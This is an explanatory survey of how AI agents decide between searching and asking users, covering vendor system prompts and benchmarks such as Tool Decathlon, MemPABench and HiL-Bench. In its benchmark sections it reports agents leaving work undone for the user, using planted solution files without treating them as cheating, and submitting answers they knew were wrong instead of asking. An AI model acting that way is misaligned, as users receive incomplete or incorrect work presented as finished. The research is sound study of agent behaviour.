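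A neighboring section covers agents that misjudge what they have access to. Claude doesn't see all its tools at the start of a conversation, so it must call a tool that searches for others before telling a user that it can't access a calendar or past conversations. An agent that skips this step may ask the user for information it could have found with a tool it hadn't seen.

By October 30, Anthropic had removed "acting_vs_clarifying" from the Opus 4.7 prompt. The new version has a narrower rule that if Claude doesn't know what a phrase such as "my team" or "my location" refers to, it should search for a suitable tool instead of asking the user. For "did my team win last night", it may have to search twice, first for the user's team and then for the score. Anthropic tells Claude to search for tools readily and without asking permission. That is reasonable for the search itself, but what Claude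 then reads with those tools may be private.

The same version says Claude must ask for a child's age and weight if someone wants to know how much of an over-the-counter medicine to give the child and mentions neither. Only the parent knows these, but the manufacturer publishes the product's label, so Claude then looks that up and confirms it against an official copy. If it can't find the label, it must not give a number from memory, and refers the person to the printed label, a pharmacist or a doctor. Claude assumes nothing because a small error could seriously harm an infant.

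Anthropic's newer models have a shorter general rule. The June 9 prompt in *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) tells Claude to try to address even an ambiguous request before asking for clarification, and to ask no more than one question per response. The September 1 prompt in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) keeps the first part but drops the one-question limit. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (Anthropic, 2026) still has both parts in its November 9 version, along with the rule on children's medicine.

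Anthropic may still want Claude to try tools first, even though the section is missing. Newer models may do it without the reminder, or Anthropic may have moved the instruction to one of the blocks it doesn't publish. A leaked copy of such a block shows how these rules can get shorter. For Fable 5, Anthropic recommended one search for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. For Fable 5.1, it replaced these numbers with an instruction to use as many tool calls as a good answer needs, "and no more". Breunig suspects the model may have followed the earlier numbers too literally.

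### Shorter rules for newer models

Both companies now advise developers to write less. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, which was in use by June 2026 and predates the current GPT-6.2, warns against words such as "always" and "never" for matters of judgment, including when to search and when to ask. Codex's plan-mode prompt, from earlier that year, is full of such words.

OpenAI suggests that the agent ask only if the missing information would materially change the answer or create a meaningful risk. The question should be narrow. In a customer-service example, an agent that lacks evidence asks for "the smallest missing field", which might be an order number rather than the customer's full account details.

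The guide also replaces GPT-5's cap on tool calls with what OpenAI calls a retrieval budget. For an ordinary question, the agent starts with one broad search. It searches again if the results don't answer the main question, if it still needs a particular fact, date or owner, or if it has to read a specific document. It doesn't search again just to improve its phrasing or add examples. Under GPT-5's strictest limit, an agent had to stop after two calls even if one more would have given it the answer, whereas a retrieval budget lets it continue while it lacks something it needs.

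In *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic gives a short rule that Claude should pause only before a destructive or irreversible action, for a real change in the scope of the task, or for input that only the user can provide. Anthropic says there is no need to list every case, because the model follows brief instructions well. It also warns that Fable 5 can gather more context than routine work needs, and suggests an instruction telling the model to act once it has enough information.

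Anthropic has a separate passage for work that nobody is watching. Claude should not ask before taking reversible actions that follow from the request, because a question would hold up the work. But it may stop if it needs input that only the user can give. OpenAI's persistence passage for GPT-5 made no such exception. An unattended Claude following Anthropic's instruction would finish the layout of the monthly report and leave the disputed figure for the user to settle.

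### The constitution and the Model Spec

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how each company wants its models to behave in general. Both treat asking the user a question as something to weigh against the harm of a wrong guess.

Anthropic wants Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. On long autonomous tasks, Claude should look for ways to avoid delays from waiting for a person. It can ask someone its question while it keeps working, or make its choices clear and easy to reverse. Anthropic considers pausing most worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action.

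OpenAI's Model Spec says the model should generally attempt an ambiguous request and state its assumptions. It should ask first if the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious, or if the task is too unclear to attempt with reasonable confidence.

These principles support the rules on irreversible actions and stated assumptions, but the detail about how hard an agent should look before it asks comes from the prompts.

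### Where the instructions differ

The table compares the main instructions. The last column covers what happens if the agent asks and gets no reply.

| Instructions | What the agent looks up | When it should still ask | If the user doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 persistence passage (August 2025) | Whatever it needs to choose a reasonable approach | Never to confirm or clarify an assumption | It doesn't ask, and documents its assumption at the end |
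| Codex plan mode (early 2026) | Every fact that inspection can supply, with at least one look before any question | Several candidates remain, a name or context is missing, or a preference would change the plan | It adopts the recommended option for a preference and lists it as an assumption |
| Claude Opus 4.7 prompt (April 2026) | Anything that an available tool could supply | It can't answer the request without the missing information | No rule |
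| GPT-5.5 guide (by June 2026) | Enough to answer the main request, starting with one broad search | The missing information would change the answer or create a real risk | No rule |
| Claude Fable 5 guide (2026) | Enough to act on | Before a destructive step, for a change of scope, or for input only the user has | It ends its turn and waits |

The instructions agree most on what the agent should look up. Apart from GPT-5's strict search limit, none of them has the agent ask the user for a fact it could easily find. They differ more on information that the user holds. Codex in plan mode should ask about any preference that changes the plan, while Claude in chat should guess at minor preferences. Much of this difference comes from the setting. A user can read and correct a chat answer in a minute, but a wrong choice in a software plan may only show up after hours of work.

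Using a default when the user doesn't answer is safest in Codex's plan mode, because the default is only part of a plan that the user has yet to approve. The same rule would be dangerous in an agent that sends emails. If it recommended the higher sales figure and got no answer for fifteen minutes, it would send that figure to the team. Anthropic recommends waiting for input that only the user has, which may delay the report until morning but avoids sending the wrong figure.

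### The case for an interview first

Some developers would rather answer questions at the start. In a discussion of the Opus 4.7 prompt on the forum Hacker News, a user called embedding-shape objected to the line about making a reasonable attempt instead of interviewing the person. The user had tried similar instructions, found that "the results are never good", and preferred an agent that clears up ambiguities before it starts. Another commenter has the model interview them before every plan and saves the answers in a file that overrides everything else, because they find that their intent otherwise gets lost in the chat transcript.

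These are the experiences of a few committed users, but Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic employee, gives similar advice in the company's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026). He writes that the quality of the model's work now depends mainly on how well he can clarify what he has left open. If a request is too vague, Claude falls back on common industry practice, which may not suit the project. Users also leave out details so obvious to them that they would never write them down, though they would recognize them at once. The agent can't find these details in any file, and the user may not think to mention them unless the agent asks.

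Shihipar therefore has Claude interview him one question at a time, starting with questions whose answers would change the software's design. For visual design, he asks for several quick mock-ups because he knows what he likes only when he sees it. He does this early because a small change in the specification can lead to very different code, which is hard to undo later.

The best argument for looking first is that the agent can then ask better questions, offering the candidates it found instead of asking the user to describe the system. The user also has more patience left for questions whose answers aren't in any file.

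The objection on Hacker News was to Anthropic's rule about minor details, not its rule about trying tools. A developer can want a long interview about the purpose of a feature and still be annoyed when the agent asks which folder the code is in. Codex's plan mode already searches first, then asks as many questions as the plan needs. The remaining dispute is over which details count as minor. Anthropic leaves that to Claude, which has to judge how much the user cares about something they haven't mentioned.

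## Experiments where the answer can be found in files or past messages

An instruction to look before asking helps only if the agent can find and recognize the answer. Researchers test this with tasks in which the missing information is already in files, applications or old conversations, so the agent doesn't need to ask the user for it.

### Vague instructions with a definite answer

Li and colleagues wrote deliberately vague instructions for the office, teaching and technical tasks in the Tool Decathlon. In one task, the agent audits the security of a group of servers and then has to "update to Week3 sheet" in an online spreadsheet. The instruction doesn't describe the format, so the agent has to copy it from the Week1 and Week2 sheets. In another, the agent reads emails about accepted papers and has to "update my personal page". It must find the page's files on GitHub and work out which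 ones to change.

The benchmark covers 32 applications with 604 tools. The agent has about 70 tools in an average task and can take up to 100 turns. It gets only the applications useful for the task, so it has fewer places to look than it would in a real office.

In October 2025 the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of the tasks on average and GPT-5 completed 30.6%. Claude succeeded in all three attempts on only 20.4% of the tasks. By July 2026 Anthropic was reporting an average of 80.6% for Claude Opus 5, which succeeded in all three attempts on 73.1% of the tasks. The two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic used its own harness and a June 2026 version of the benchmark, for which people had reviewed every instruction, answer and checking script. Corrections from that review probably explain some of the rise, but hardly all of it.

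Many of the early failures came from agents that stopped looking too soon. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4 had to go through the work of more than ten developers and add every new item to a shared list. It ended up with 91 entries instead of 116. Another agent had to analyze hit songs for each year of the 1940s. It did 1940, then told the user that the same steps would work for the other nine years. The agent didn't ask the user a question, but it left them work that it could have done itself.

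An agent can also search well and still fail a task that is scored pass or fail. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4 had to pick the best of several saved versions of a model, but the folder contained no test scores. It searched the file names for "result", "log" and "accuracy", found nothing useful, and then ran the test program on each version. A less persistent agent might have asked the user where the scores were. Claude identified the right version but failed the task because it didn't upload some images.

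Li and colleagues also tell the agent in its system prompt not to seek confirmation or feedback, since the user will not provide any more information. The benchmark therefore can't show whether an agent would otherwise have asked about the Week3 format, or what it would do if the Week1 and Week2 sheets were missing. It might ask, or it might make up a layout. Because every instruction has an answer in the environment, an agent loses no points by never asking.

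### Seeing a file, opening it and using it

Agents sometimes come across an answer and do nothing with it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by planting complete solutions in three existing benchmarks. Terminal-Bench has tasks at a computer's command line, SWE-Bench Verified has bugs to fix in real software, and AppWorld has everyday jobs in simulated apps such as email and calendars. In the first two, the solution was in a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, the agent could get it by running an extra command that, according to the help text, "returns the complete solution to this task".

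A run counted as a discovery if the file's name or the command's description appeared in the agent's context. It counted as an interaction if the agent then ran any command that mentioned the solution, for example to read the file. Each cell of the table gives the share of runs with a discovery, followed by the share with an interaction.

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-120b | GLM-4.7 | Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned |
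|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2%, 37.1% | 78.6%, 49.9% | 79.7%, 50.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98.2%, 17.4% | 53.4%, 5.9% | 93.9%, 14.8% |
| AppWorld | 97.5%, 0.5% | 100.0%, 0.3% | 90.8%, 6.3% |

Engländer and colleagues had a language model read what two of the agents wrote in the three steps after each time they saw the solution, and it found no case where an agent suspected a trap or thought using the solution would be cheating. When gpt-oss-120b left the file alone on Terminal-Bench, it didn't mention the file in half of the cases, mentioned it and moved on in another 45%, and preferred its own approach in about 5%. This isn't conclusive, because an agent may have reasons that it doesn't write down. Giving the file a more explicit name also made little difference. On SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b opened "SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md" in 7.0% of runs, slightly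 less often than "SOLUTION.sh".

Engländer and colleagues then varied the prompt for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench. They began with a basic prompt, added an instruction to explore the environment before starting, and then tried three more additions one at a time.

| Prompt | Interacted with the planted solution | Success with a planted solution | Success on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
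| Basic | 23.1% | 48.5% | 40.0% |
| Explore first | 29.3% | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| Explore first and be curious | 30.1% | 52.6% | 42.4% |
| Explore first and reflect after each command | 30.6% | 53.4% | 42.9% |
| Explore first and investigate every file found | 37.1% | 55.9% | 44.5% |

The instruction to investigate every file worked best, and general encouragement to be curious added very little. The same instruction gave the best results on the original tasks, so it seems useful beyond this artificial setup. The main Terminal-Bench results already include it, so the 37.1% for gpt-oss-120b reflects how the agent behaves when explicitly told to investigate.

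A reminder at the right moment had a larger effect. Engländer and colleagues inserted a message when the file first appeared, asking the agent whether anything it had seen might be relevant, and interactions rose from 37% to 53%. A real harness can't time a reminder this precisely because it can't identify which file matters. The standing instruction to reflect after every command doesn't depend on identifying the file, but it raised interactions by only about one percentage point.

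An agent that interacts with the planted file may not use the solution in it. Without the file, gpt-oss-120b succeeded on 44.5% of Terminal-Bench runs, and adding the file raised success by 11 points. If the agent had opened the file equally often on easy and hard tasks and always followed what it read, the rise would have been about 21 points. On SWE-Bench, success rose by 1 point, compared with 9 under the same assumptions. When the task prompt told the agent to find the file and run it, the agent interacted with it in 95% of runs and succeeded in 82%.

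In the report example, the agent might list the folder and see a file called "recipient changes" without opening it, or it might open the file and still email last month's recipients. In the second case, the agent would look diligent in a log of its tool calls. Rules such as Codex's requirement of at least one search before any question have this weakness, because a harness can count searches much more easily than it can check whether the agent took the results into account.

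The agent's setup also mattered. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution 11% of the time at the lowest reasoning setting and 37% at the highest. Giving it a file-editing tool on SWE-Bench cut interactions from 17% to 11%, even though it then solved more tasks. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with an editor go straight to editing. They tried three kinds of fine-tuning to make agents pay more attention, including one that removed files partway through a task, but none helped.

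These results are probably too pessimistic for ordinary lookups, because the agents weren't expecting the planted solutions, whereas an agent that needs last month's format is already looking for last month's report. Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents do use the environment to fetch information they expect. They also tested models from 2025, not frontier models. Because the agents had no ask tool, the study can't show whether an agent that overlooked an answer would then have asked the user for it.

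### Preferences that users have already shown

Agents can also search past conversations, especially to learn how a user likes to work. One user may want the agent to check before it sends anything, while another finds this tiresome. If the second user has already complained about being asked for approval, the agent could learn this from the record instead of asking again.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, built the benchmark MemPABench to test whether agents learn such preferences. It scores whether the agent chooses the way of helping that the user prefers, including when to act alone, how much to explain and how to ask for missing details. Despite the paper's title, it doesn't count repeated questions.

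The benchmark has four simulated users based on characters from two television comedies, with names and workplaces changed so that models can't recognize them. Each user has 14 preferences for work and 14 for personal life, and about a third differ between the two. The agent helps each user through 99 sessions over four simulated months. In 94 of them, it learns from live conversation. The other five are scripted incidents in which the agent's action has an unwanted consequence and the user changes a preference.

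The users never state their preferences outright but show them through their reactions, for example by objecting to a reminder that the agent sent unprompted. Each task also lacks a detail that is in neither the environment nor the opening request, and the user supplies it only at a set point. So the agent often needs the user, and it should have learned from earlier sessions how to involve them.

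At the set point, the agent must call a tool and select one setting, such as "High" or "Low" for unprompted contact. The harness then applies it. After the last session, Li and colleagues tested all 28 preferences for each user three times. They removed the earlier conversations from the agent's context, so the agent could use only what its memory system supplied.

The experiment compared four memory systems. File memory condenses old conversations into one document, which the agent reads in full every time. Simple retrieval stores the original messages and fetches those closest in meaning to the user's latest message. Mem0 and MemOS store memories in their own formats and also use the user's latest message to search them. The table gives averages over four models. In the last two columns, the agent scores only if it gets both answers right.

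| Memory | Correct setting | Correct at work and in personal life, where they differ | Correct before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Simple retrieval | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| File memory | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |

Random choice would give 45.2% in the first column, so three of the four systems were no better than having no memory, and even file memory added only about 10 points. When Li and colleagues told the agent the right setting, it chose correctly 99% of the time, which shows that the systems failed mostly because the preference did not reach the agent.

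The retrieval systems often stored the preference but didn't fetch it. In a sample of 334 tests with these systems, the agent's input contained a relevant preference only 7 times, compared with 60 out of 111 for file memory. In one case, all four systems had stored a user's objection to an unprompted reminder, but only file memory showed it to the agent, which then correctly chose "Low". With the other three, the agent chose "High". The search query is a likely cause, because a new request about a meeting resembles old messages about meetings far more than a complaint about a reminder.

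Using a more capable model didn't solve the problem. With file memory, the four models averaged between 57% and 63%, and Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The gain from file memory varied widely between users, from about 4 points to about 20, and one user accounts for half of the total gain. With only four users, the average gain could easily differ for another group.

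The agents did worst on preferences about how to ask for information and handle several topics at once, with 34% to 44% correct depending on the memory system. Some of these errors had nothing to do with memory, since even when Li and colleagues told the agent how the user liked to be questioned, it often asked too little and assumed the missing facts. An agent can therefore annoy a user with needless confirmations and still fail to ask for information it needs.

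MemPABench doesn't count repeated questions, so it can't be used to estimate how many a better memory would prevent. It also tests an unusually hard kind of memory. Li and colleagues note that similar systems do well on PERMA, a benchmark about preferences for content. Searching for a plainly stated fact, such as a delivery address, would probably work better too.

### How agents search old messages, and when they stop

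The retrieval systems in MemPABench used the user's latest message as the search query. *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces REFIND, a method in which the agent writes its own queries and searches the original chat log by keyword. This also exposes the agent to private messages unrelated to the task.

In each round, the agent chooses keywords and can limit the search to a date range. It gets back the five best matches, each with the two exchanges before and after it, and saves anything useful as a note. It can then search again with better keywords, such as a name found in a message. REFIND leaves out conversations returned in earlier rounds. The search ends when the agent calls a "finish" tool or has used four rounds. A separate step then writes the answer from the notes, in date order.

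REFIND ranks each exchange partly by how well the conversation around it matches. If r₁ is the exchange's own rank and r₂ is the rank of its conversation, the score is

1/(60 + r₁) + 1/(60 + r₂)

An exchange that ranks tenth on its own but belongs to the best-matching conversation scores 0.0307, higher than the 0.0289 for one that ranks first but belongs to the twentieth-ranked conversation. This scoring helps find messages such as "yes, send it to them as well", which contain almost no searchable words but are in the middle of the right discussion.

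On six tests of memory, REFIND averaged 58.2% with the small model GPT-4o-mini. The best competing method, which first links the facts in the log into a graph, averaged 53.2%, and a single keyword search averaged 48.8%. Li and colleagues took the competing methods' scores from an earlier study that used the same model. Letting the agent revise its searches seems to help at least as much as organizing the messages in advance. But nearly all the questions in these tests are about a particular fact. An agent that doesn't realize the user has a preference about reminders won't think to search for it.

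In REFIND, the agent's judgment decides when to stop. Jiang, Li and Li (2026), in *MemRetriever*, train a model specifically for this. In each round, the model considers what it has found and what is still missing, then does one of three things:

- It runs several searches at once if it isn't sure where the evidence might be.
- It runs one precise search if it knows what is missing.
- It reviews the messages it has collected, removes duplicates and irrelevant ones, and decides whether the rest are enough.

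The search stops when a review finds the evidence sufficient or the model reaches the maximum number of rounds. The model then passes the evidence to another model, which answers the question.

Jiang and colleagues first train the model on example searches and then use reinforcement learning, with separate rewards for searching, reviewing and stopping. The search reward is the increase in the share of needed messages found, minus a penalty for the queries. If a question needs four messages, a search that takes the total from one to three gets a reward of 0.5 before the penalty. The review reward is small for removing redundant messages, and the penalty for removing useful ones is much larger. The stopping reward depends on whether another model can answer the question from the remaining messages. With this training, a model of 4 billion parameters retrieved evidence better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash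 on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about past conversations.

MemRetriever checks whether it has enough evidence but, unlike Wang and colleagues' rule for when to stop searching and ask, doesn't account for the chance that the answer isn't in the records. Its search reward requires a known set of messages to find. Neither MemRetriever nor REFIND has an action for asking the user. If the agent runs out of rounds without finding anything useful, the answering model still has to decide what to do.

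Finding the right messages doesn't guarantee the right answer either. *MOSAIC* (Tsang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the losses at each stage of answering questions about long chat histories with text, pictures, video and sound. Gemini 3.5 scored 84.6% when given exactly the facts it needed as text, and 78.3% when given the original messages and media instead. Its score fell to 70.8% when it had to rely on a search, and to 67.0% when there was also a limit on how much material could reach it. The largest loss, about 15 points, occurred even with exactly the right facts, though some of it may come from grading errors.

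### When a stored answer misleads

A search can also find a record that is no longer true. Two of the six tests of REFIND contain several versions of the same fact, and the agent has to give the current one. The agent was right 62.7% of the time when the question needed one fact, but only 8.8% of the time when the agent had to combine facts. The best rivals scored 54.0% and 7.0%, respectively.

Combining facts is harder because each may have changed. To find the manager of the office where a colleague works, the agent needs the colleague's current office and then that office's current manager. But if a question needed two such steps and each independently succeeded 63% of the time, about 39% of the answers would be right, far more than 8.8%. One possible reason for the gap is that when the first answer is outdated, the agent looks up the manager of the wrong office. GPT-4o-mini is an old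 model, and current ones would probably do better.

Keyword search is especially weak at finding updates, because an update often uses different words from the original. An agent looking for the recipients of the monthly report will find last month's email but may miss a message saying that Dana has moved to sales, since that message mentions neither the report nor its recipients. REFIND skips conversations it has already returned, which could make this worse if someone made a correction much later in the same conversation.

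Besides putting records in date order, the agent has to know whether the latest one counts. In one Tool Decathlon task, some students have handed in their homework more than once, and the instruction tells the agent to grade the latest version. A real user might well leave out that instruction. And a colleague's message from this morning doesn't overrule a decision the user made last week.

Engländer and colleagues tested an extreme case of conflicting files. They put 50 slightly wrong versions of the solution in a folder, and a hint file with a code that identified the correct one. The model gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution in only 25% of runs, compared with 37% when there was a single file. An agent that noticed the conflict could have used the hint file to resolve it, but agents can rarely resolve a conflict between two colleagues' sales figures so fully.

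Preferences also go out of date. In MemPABench, file memory more than doubled the share of changed preferences that the agent got right both before and after the change, but only to 25.4%.

A record can also be accurate and current but apply to a different situation. In a personal session, one MemPABench user asked the agent to handle one task at a time, and file memory stored this under a general heading. At work the same user wanted the agent to organize several topics together, but with three of the four models the agent chose "one at a time" in all three attempts. For preferences that differ between work and personal life, file memory did worse than no memory (14.4% against 21.8%). There were only 18 such pairs, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But in 27% of cases the agent used the setting from one context in both, so the problem goes well beyond one user.

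An agent could avoid applying a preference in the wrong context by storing, with each preference, when and where the user expressed it. It could then see that a rule came from a conversation about a family trip before applying it to a client meeting. Summaries in file memory can lose this detail. The original messages keep it, but a search may not find the right message.

### When the record holds no answer

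In all the tests above, the missing information can be found. Tsang and colleagues also removed the evidence needed to answer 139 of their 923 questions, so that the right response was to decline. They found that systems that scored well on the other questions often answered these anyway.

Tsang and colleagues also count how often a system declines a question it could have answered, because a system that always declined would otherwise get a perfect score on the 139. An agent that searches before it asks should likewise avoid both asking for information it could have found and answering without information it needs.

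MOSAIC also tests only whether a model notices that information is missing. A chatbot can then decline to answer, for example by saying that it has no record of the user's allergies. An agent ordering lunch has to go further by working out that only the user has this information and asking before it places the order.

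## Experiments where only the user has the answer

HiL-Bench, which the data company Scale AI released in April 2026, tests whether agents notice gaps that only the user can fill, like the allergies in the lunch order. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took tasks that leading models could already solve, removed or muddled a few details, and gave the agent a tool for asking a simulated human who knew those details.

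### Gaps that no search can fill

The benchmark has 300 tasks. Half come from SWE-Bench Pro, in which an agent changes a large existing program. The other half come from BIRD, in which it answers a question by writing a query in the database language SQL. Annotators put three to five blockers in each task, 1,131 in all. A blocker is a gap that only the simulated human can fill, and there are three types:

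- Missing information (42% of blockers). A question asks for the number of "quick pit stops", but nothing defines how quick a stop has to be.
- Ambiguous requests (36%). A program must handle one part of a version number "appropriately", which could mean removing it, converting it or leaving it to other code.
- Contradictory information (22%). A question asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

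Each blocker has to meet seven criteria, and the reviewers reject it if it fails one:

1. Realism: the gap could plausibly arise in real work.
2. Criticality: an agent that doesn't resolve it will get the task wrong.
3. Objectivity: it has a single, exact answer.
4. Vast search space: the agent can't reach the answer by guessing or by trying every possibility. This excludes common defaults, such as three retries, because an experienced developer would guess them.
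5. Independence: the answer to one blocker doesn't give away another.
6. No contamination: the agent can't infer the answer from anything it can read.
7. Non-contrivance: the gap grows out of the existing task and isn't a requirement from nowhere.

Trinh and colleagues also compressed the change history of the coding projects so that agents couldn't recover the original details from it. They kept only tasks that reference models solved at most 5% of the time without the ask tool and that at least one model solved close to 90% of the time with all the answers supplied. The near-zero scores without the tool therefore result from how the tasks were selected and aren't a finding about agents.

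### The simulated human and Ask-F1

The simulated human is a language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, that compares the agent's question with a list of the task's blockers and some sample questions for each. If the question targets a blocker, the agent receives the exact answer. Otherwise it receives the words "irrelevant question". The agent gets only one answer if its question covers several blockers, and none if the question is too broad to pick out a particular blocker.

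Trinh and colleagues checked this model against questions that people had labeled. When it accepted a question, it was right 97% of the time, but it rejected 9% of the valid questions, which the researchers consider the more harmful error. They added sample questions to the tasks where the model did worst until it recognized more than 85% of the valid questions in each.

HiL-Bench scores an agent's questions with two numbers. Precision is the share of its questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that it resolves by asking. Ask-F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

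Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays low if either number is low. Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different blocker. Recall is 80%, but precision is 8%, so Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%, which would reward the agent for asking the user too many questions.

HiL-Bench counts a question as the same mistake whether a file already contained the answer, the question was too vague, or it concerned a detail that didn't affect the result. Its precision score therefore doesn't measure how many questions were avoidable.

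### How much the agents missed

Trinh and colleagues ran four leading models of early 2026 in SWE-agent, a research harness for coding agents. The pass rates below are pass@3, the share of tasks that a model solved in at least one of three attempts. Recall is the share of blockers that the model resolved.

| Model | Database: all information given | Database: ask tool | Database: recall | Coding: all information given | Coding: ask tool | Coding: recall |
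|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

All four models did far worse when they had to ask the user for missing information. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per database task, although these tasks have four blockers on average and each question can resolve only one.

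The pass rates understate how well the agents notice gaps, because missing one blocker is enough to fail a task. Recall is a better measure of this. If Claude had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts and, given three attempts, would do so at least once on 36% of tasks, which is close to its actual 39.3%.

Newer models score much higher. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, with 79.67%. Claude Fable 5.2 had 77.33%, too close to rank one above the other. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.33% on the leaderboard but 24% for both halves together in the paper, so it isn't safe to compare leaderboard scores with the paper's. Within the leaderboard, Fable 5.2 solved about twice as many tasks as Opus 4.6.

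Opus 4.6 passed about 80% of tasks over both halves when it had all the information from the start. The best models now do about as well when they have to ask for it. They would probably do better with full information, so some gap between the two conditions is likely to remain. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, and developers may have trained models on similar ones. The pass rate also doesn't measure how many needless questions an agent asked.

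### Looking reveals which questions to ask

In a smaller experiment, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks and the ask tool but removed every tool for inspecting the environment, so Claude couldn't read the table layouts, run a query or look up how the business defined its terms. Its recall fell from 61% to 11%.

No blocker has an answer in the environment, so the tools couldn't have answered any of these questions, but Claude needed the tools to find out what to ask. In one task, for example, the agent has to filter by "overall" rating. The request sounds complete until the agent opens the table and finds seven rating columns with similar labels and no indication of which one is meant. The drop was largest for missing and ambiguous information, and smallest for contradictions, which an agent can often spot in the request.

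So looking first saves the user from avoidable questions and also leads the agent to the necessary ones. Theories of when to search tend to leave out this second benefit. In the model by Wang and colleagues, an agent should search only if it might find the missing detail. Searching can't resolve a blocker, so under their rule the agent should ask at once. That is correct for an agent that already knows which detail is missing, but in HiL-Bench agents usually don't know this until they have looked around.

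The result also complicates PROUR's rule of settling the user's goal first, which Li and colleagues chose because the goal may determine what to look up. In HiL-Bench, understanding the goal can itself require looking something up, because the possible meanings of "overall rating" depend on which columns exist. An agent that hasn't seen the columns might sample five interpretations of the request and find no disagreement among them.

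PROUR could still handle this case, because the agent can open the table as an ordinary action. Once it has seen the seven columns, it should interpret the request in several different ways and therefore ask the user. Asking first makes sense once the agent can see competing goals, as with the passenger who wants a "later" flight, but it works badly as a rule for the start of a task, when the agent doesn't yet know enough to see that the request is ambiguous.

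The size of the drop is partly due to the benchmark's design, because the annotators chose gaps that would emerge during the work. Taking away the tools would make much less difference with the passenger's request, since an agent can see that "later" is vague without looking anything up. The experiment also covered only one model and only the database tasks, and it compared looking with not looking at all. A direct test of whether to look or ask first would give two agents the same tools and have one of them ask its questions before using any.

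Still, the result supports OpenAI's decision to have Codex explore before asking questions in plan mode. It also suggests that requiring at least one search before the first question is too weak a rule, because blockers appear at different points in a task. An agent that explores, asks everything it can think of and then works without asking again will miss the blockers that appear later.

### When suggestive evidence passes for an answer

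Exploring can also lead an agent to mistake suggestive evidence for the user's answer and so not ask, which is called false self-resolution. The agent that left out the disputed sales figure after finding an email from finance made this mistake.

Agents seem especially likely to guess instead of asking when they write code. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of blockers in the database tasks but only 35% in the coding tasks, and the precision of its questions fell from 54% to 26%. GPT-5.5 resolved 55% of the coding blockers, but none of the other nine models in the fuller results resolved more than about 36%. Trinh and colleagues explain that the many cross-references in a large codebase lead agents toward plausible but incorrect implementations. An agent that has to handle part of a version number "appropriately" might find another function that removes that part and do the same. Models also know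 a lot about common engineering practice, so they can usually make a reasonable guess.

Missing information is often easier to recognize in a database task, because an agent can't work out from general knowledge how short a pit stop must be to count as "quick" at a particular company. But in these tasks too, confusing tables and irrelevant business notes led agents to settle on the wrong column or definition.

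Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed attempts by what went wrong. It agreed closely with itself on repeated runs, but people only spot-checked its labels, so the categories are approximate. The three model families failed in different ways:

- The GPT models usually didn't notice the gap and built on a wrong belief. Asked for mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another task, it used a column called "economic_resilience" although the business notes stated that no such column existed.
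- Claude Opus 4.6 explored for a long time, using up to five times as many tokens as other models. It sometimes recognized that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, more than any of the others, but many were too broad to get an answer.

*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) highlights that Claude knew it was stuck in 45% of its "alignment failures", meaning cases in which an agent pursues the wrong objective or makes something up. The figure is weaker than it sounds because it represents nine of 20 failures on the database tasks, all from runs in which Claude had no ask tool. With the tool, the count was eight of 20. GPT-5.3-Codex was not far behind, with 12 of 34 in the same category, although only Claude explicitly said that a task was impossible.

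In the eight cases with the tool, the agents had evidence that their answer was wrong and a way to ask the user, but they submitted the answer anyway. This is a separate problem, because better detection of missing information wouldn't have helped them.

### Stronger instructions to ask

The follow-up *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial and open-source harnesses instead of SWE-agent. The harnesses included Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, Codex with GPT-5.5, Google's Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenCode with GLM 5.1.

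With their standard settings, these agents rarely asked questions. Claude Code solved about 3% of the tasks and Codex about 7%. This was partly because some harnesses strongly discourage or even prevent questions once the agent has moved from planning to implementation, which works poorly when blockers appear halfway through the work.

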